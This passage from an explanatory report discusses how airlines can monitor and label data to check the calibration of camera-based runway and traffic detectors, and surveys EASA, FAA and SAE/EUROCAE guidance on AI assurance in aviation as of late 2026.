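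A second sensor might help detect camera errors in service without labeled data. For example, satellite navigation may place the aircraft on course for the runway while the camera's position estimate implies the taxiway. For traffic, a monitor can compare the camera's detections with radar tracks or with the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and it can't detect an error they share, such as a wrong runway position in a common database.

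### Labels from flight records

An airline can label runway images after each landing. The flight record gives the aircraft's position and orientation when each image was taken, and the coordinates of the runway's corners are known from surveys. Projecting those corners into the image from the recorded position gives the pixels where the detector should have found them. Valentin and colleagues use the same projection, but from an estimated position.

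These labels are accurate enough to reveal a missed runway, or a box on the taxiway, but often too coarse to check a margin of error in pixels. With a focal length of 4,000 pixels, an error of 0.1° in the recorded orientation shifts the labelled runway by about 7 pixels, and an error of 1 metre in the recorded sideways position shifts it by 4 pixels at a distance of 1 km. The best corner networks on LARD had average errors below 1 pixel, so a comparison with such labels would make even a perfectly calibrated network look badly overconfident. For that check, the airline needs more precise position and orientation data, or people to mark the corners by hand.

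Traffic is harder to label. Records of broadcast positions can show which aircraft were nearby and whether the camera should have seen them. But they leave out gliders, drones and other aircraft that don't broadcast, and a camera may be the only warning of those. A miss rate calculated from these records therefore applies only to aircraft that broadcast their positions.

The airline also has to decide in advance which images to keep. If the aircraft saves only the frames that triggered an alert, nobody can count the misses. Saving a random sample of all frames avoids this problem. Sampling more frames from rare conditions gives better estimates for those conditions, provided the analysis weights the samples correctly. The airline can then use airport weather reports to sort the flights by visibility and rain.

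Runway labels accumulate quickly. If an airline flies 200 approaches a day and 5% are hazy, it collects 300 hazy approaches in a month, roughly the number needed for a 1% limit. But if those approaches are all at the same few airports, they are not 300 independent cases, and the result may not apply to other airports. Close encounters with other aircraft are much rarer, so evidence about traffic alerts will take longer to collect.

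### What regulators and standards bodies ask

EASA distinguishes systems that assist a person (Level 1), cooperate with one (Level 2) or operate with little human involvement (Level 3). A system that only alerts the crew would normally belong in Level 1. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. It lists the operational design domain and "learning assurance" (evidence about the data and training behind a network) among the new concepts EASA developed for data-driven AI. In June, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, and invited comments until 12 August.

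The corresponding rules are also still proposals. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in November 2025 and describes it as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the pilot school FTE Jerez names the operational domain and risk assessment among the proposal's main subjects. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for specific domains of aviation.

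In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says a developer should show that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". It offers questions as reference points for other authorities to adapt, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. The paper also lists configuration control and change management, but it doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty estimates.

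Two groups of researchers at DLR, the German aerospace centre, have tried to turn the guidance into working methods. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, interpret it as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that those conditions match the training distribution. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a network. A team therefore has to decide for itself how finely to divide conditions such as fog or dusk, and how many flights each division needs.

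The EASA-Daedalean reports come closer to addressing calibration. The first, from 2020, proposed a W-shaped development process, which extends the usual aircraft development cycle with steps for managing data, training the network and verifying what it has learned. The process ends with an independent check of whether the data were complete and representative enough for the requirements. The second report includes a section on estimating and validating uncertainty. It says that performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if incoming data match the distribution identified during development. But a disclaimer states that the report should not be read as binding advice or as a guide to future certification.

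The FAA published the study by Balduzzi and colleagues in May 2022. According to the announcement in AVweb (2022), a key objective was to assess the W-shaped process to help inform future FAA certification policy. The research study gives no separate calibration figures for each kind of weather or light.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are still jointly preparing the main industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases should follow in June 2027.

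None of these documents was binding in late 2026, so none yet required developers to show calibration separately for fog, dusk or a new camera. The final wording of EASA's specifications and ED-324 could change that, and an authority can also ask for such evidence in an individual project. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, had said that an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.
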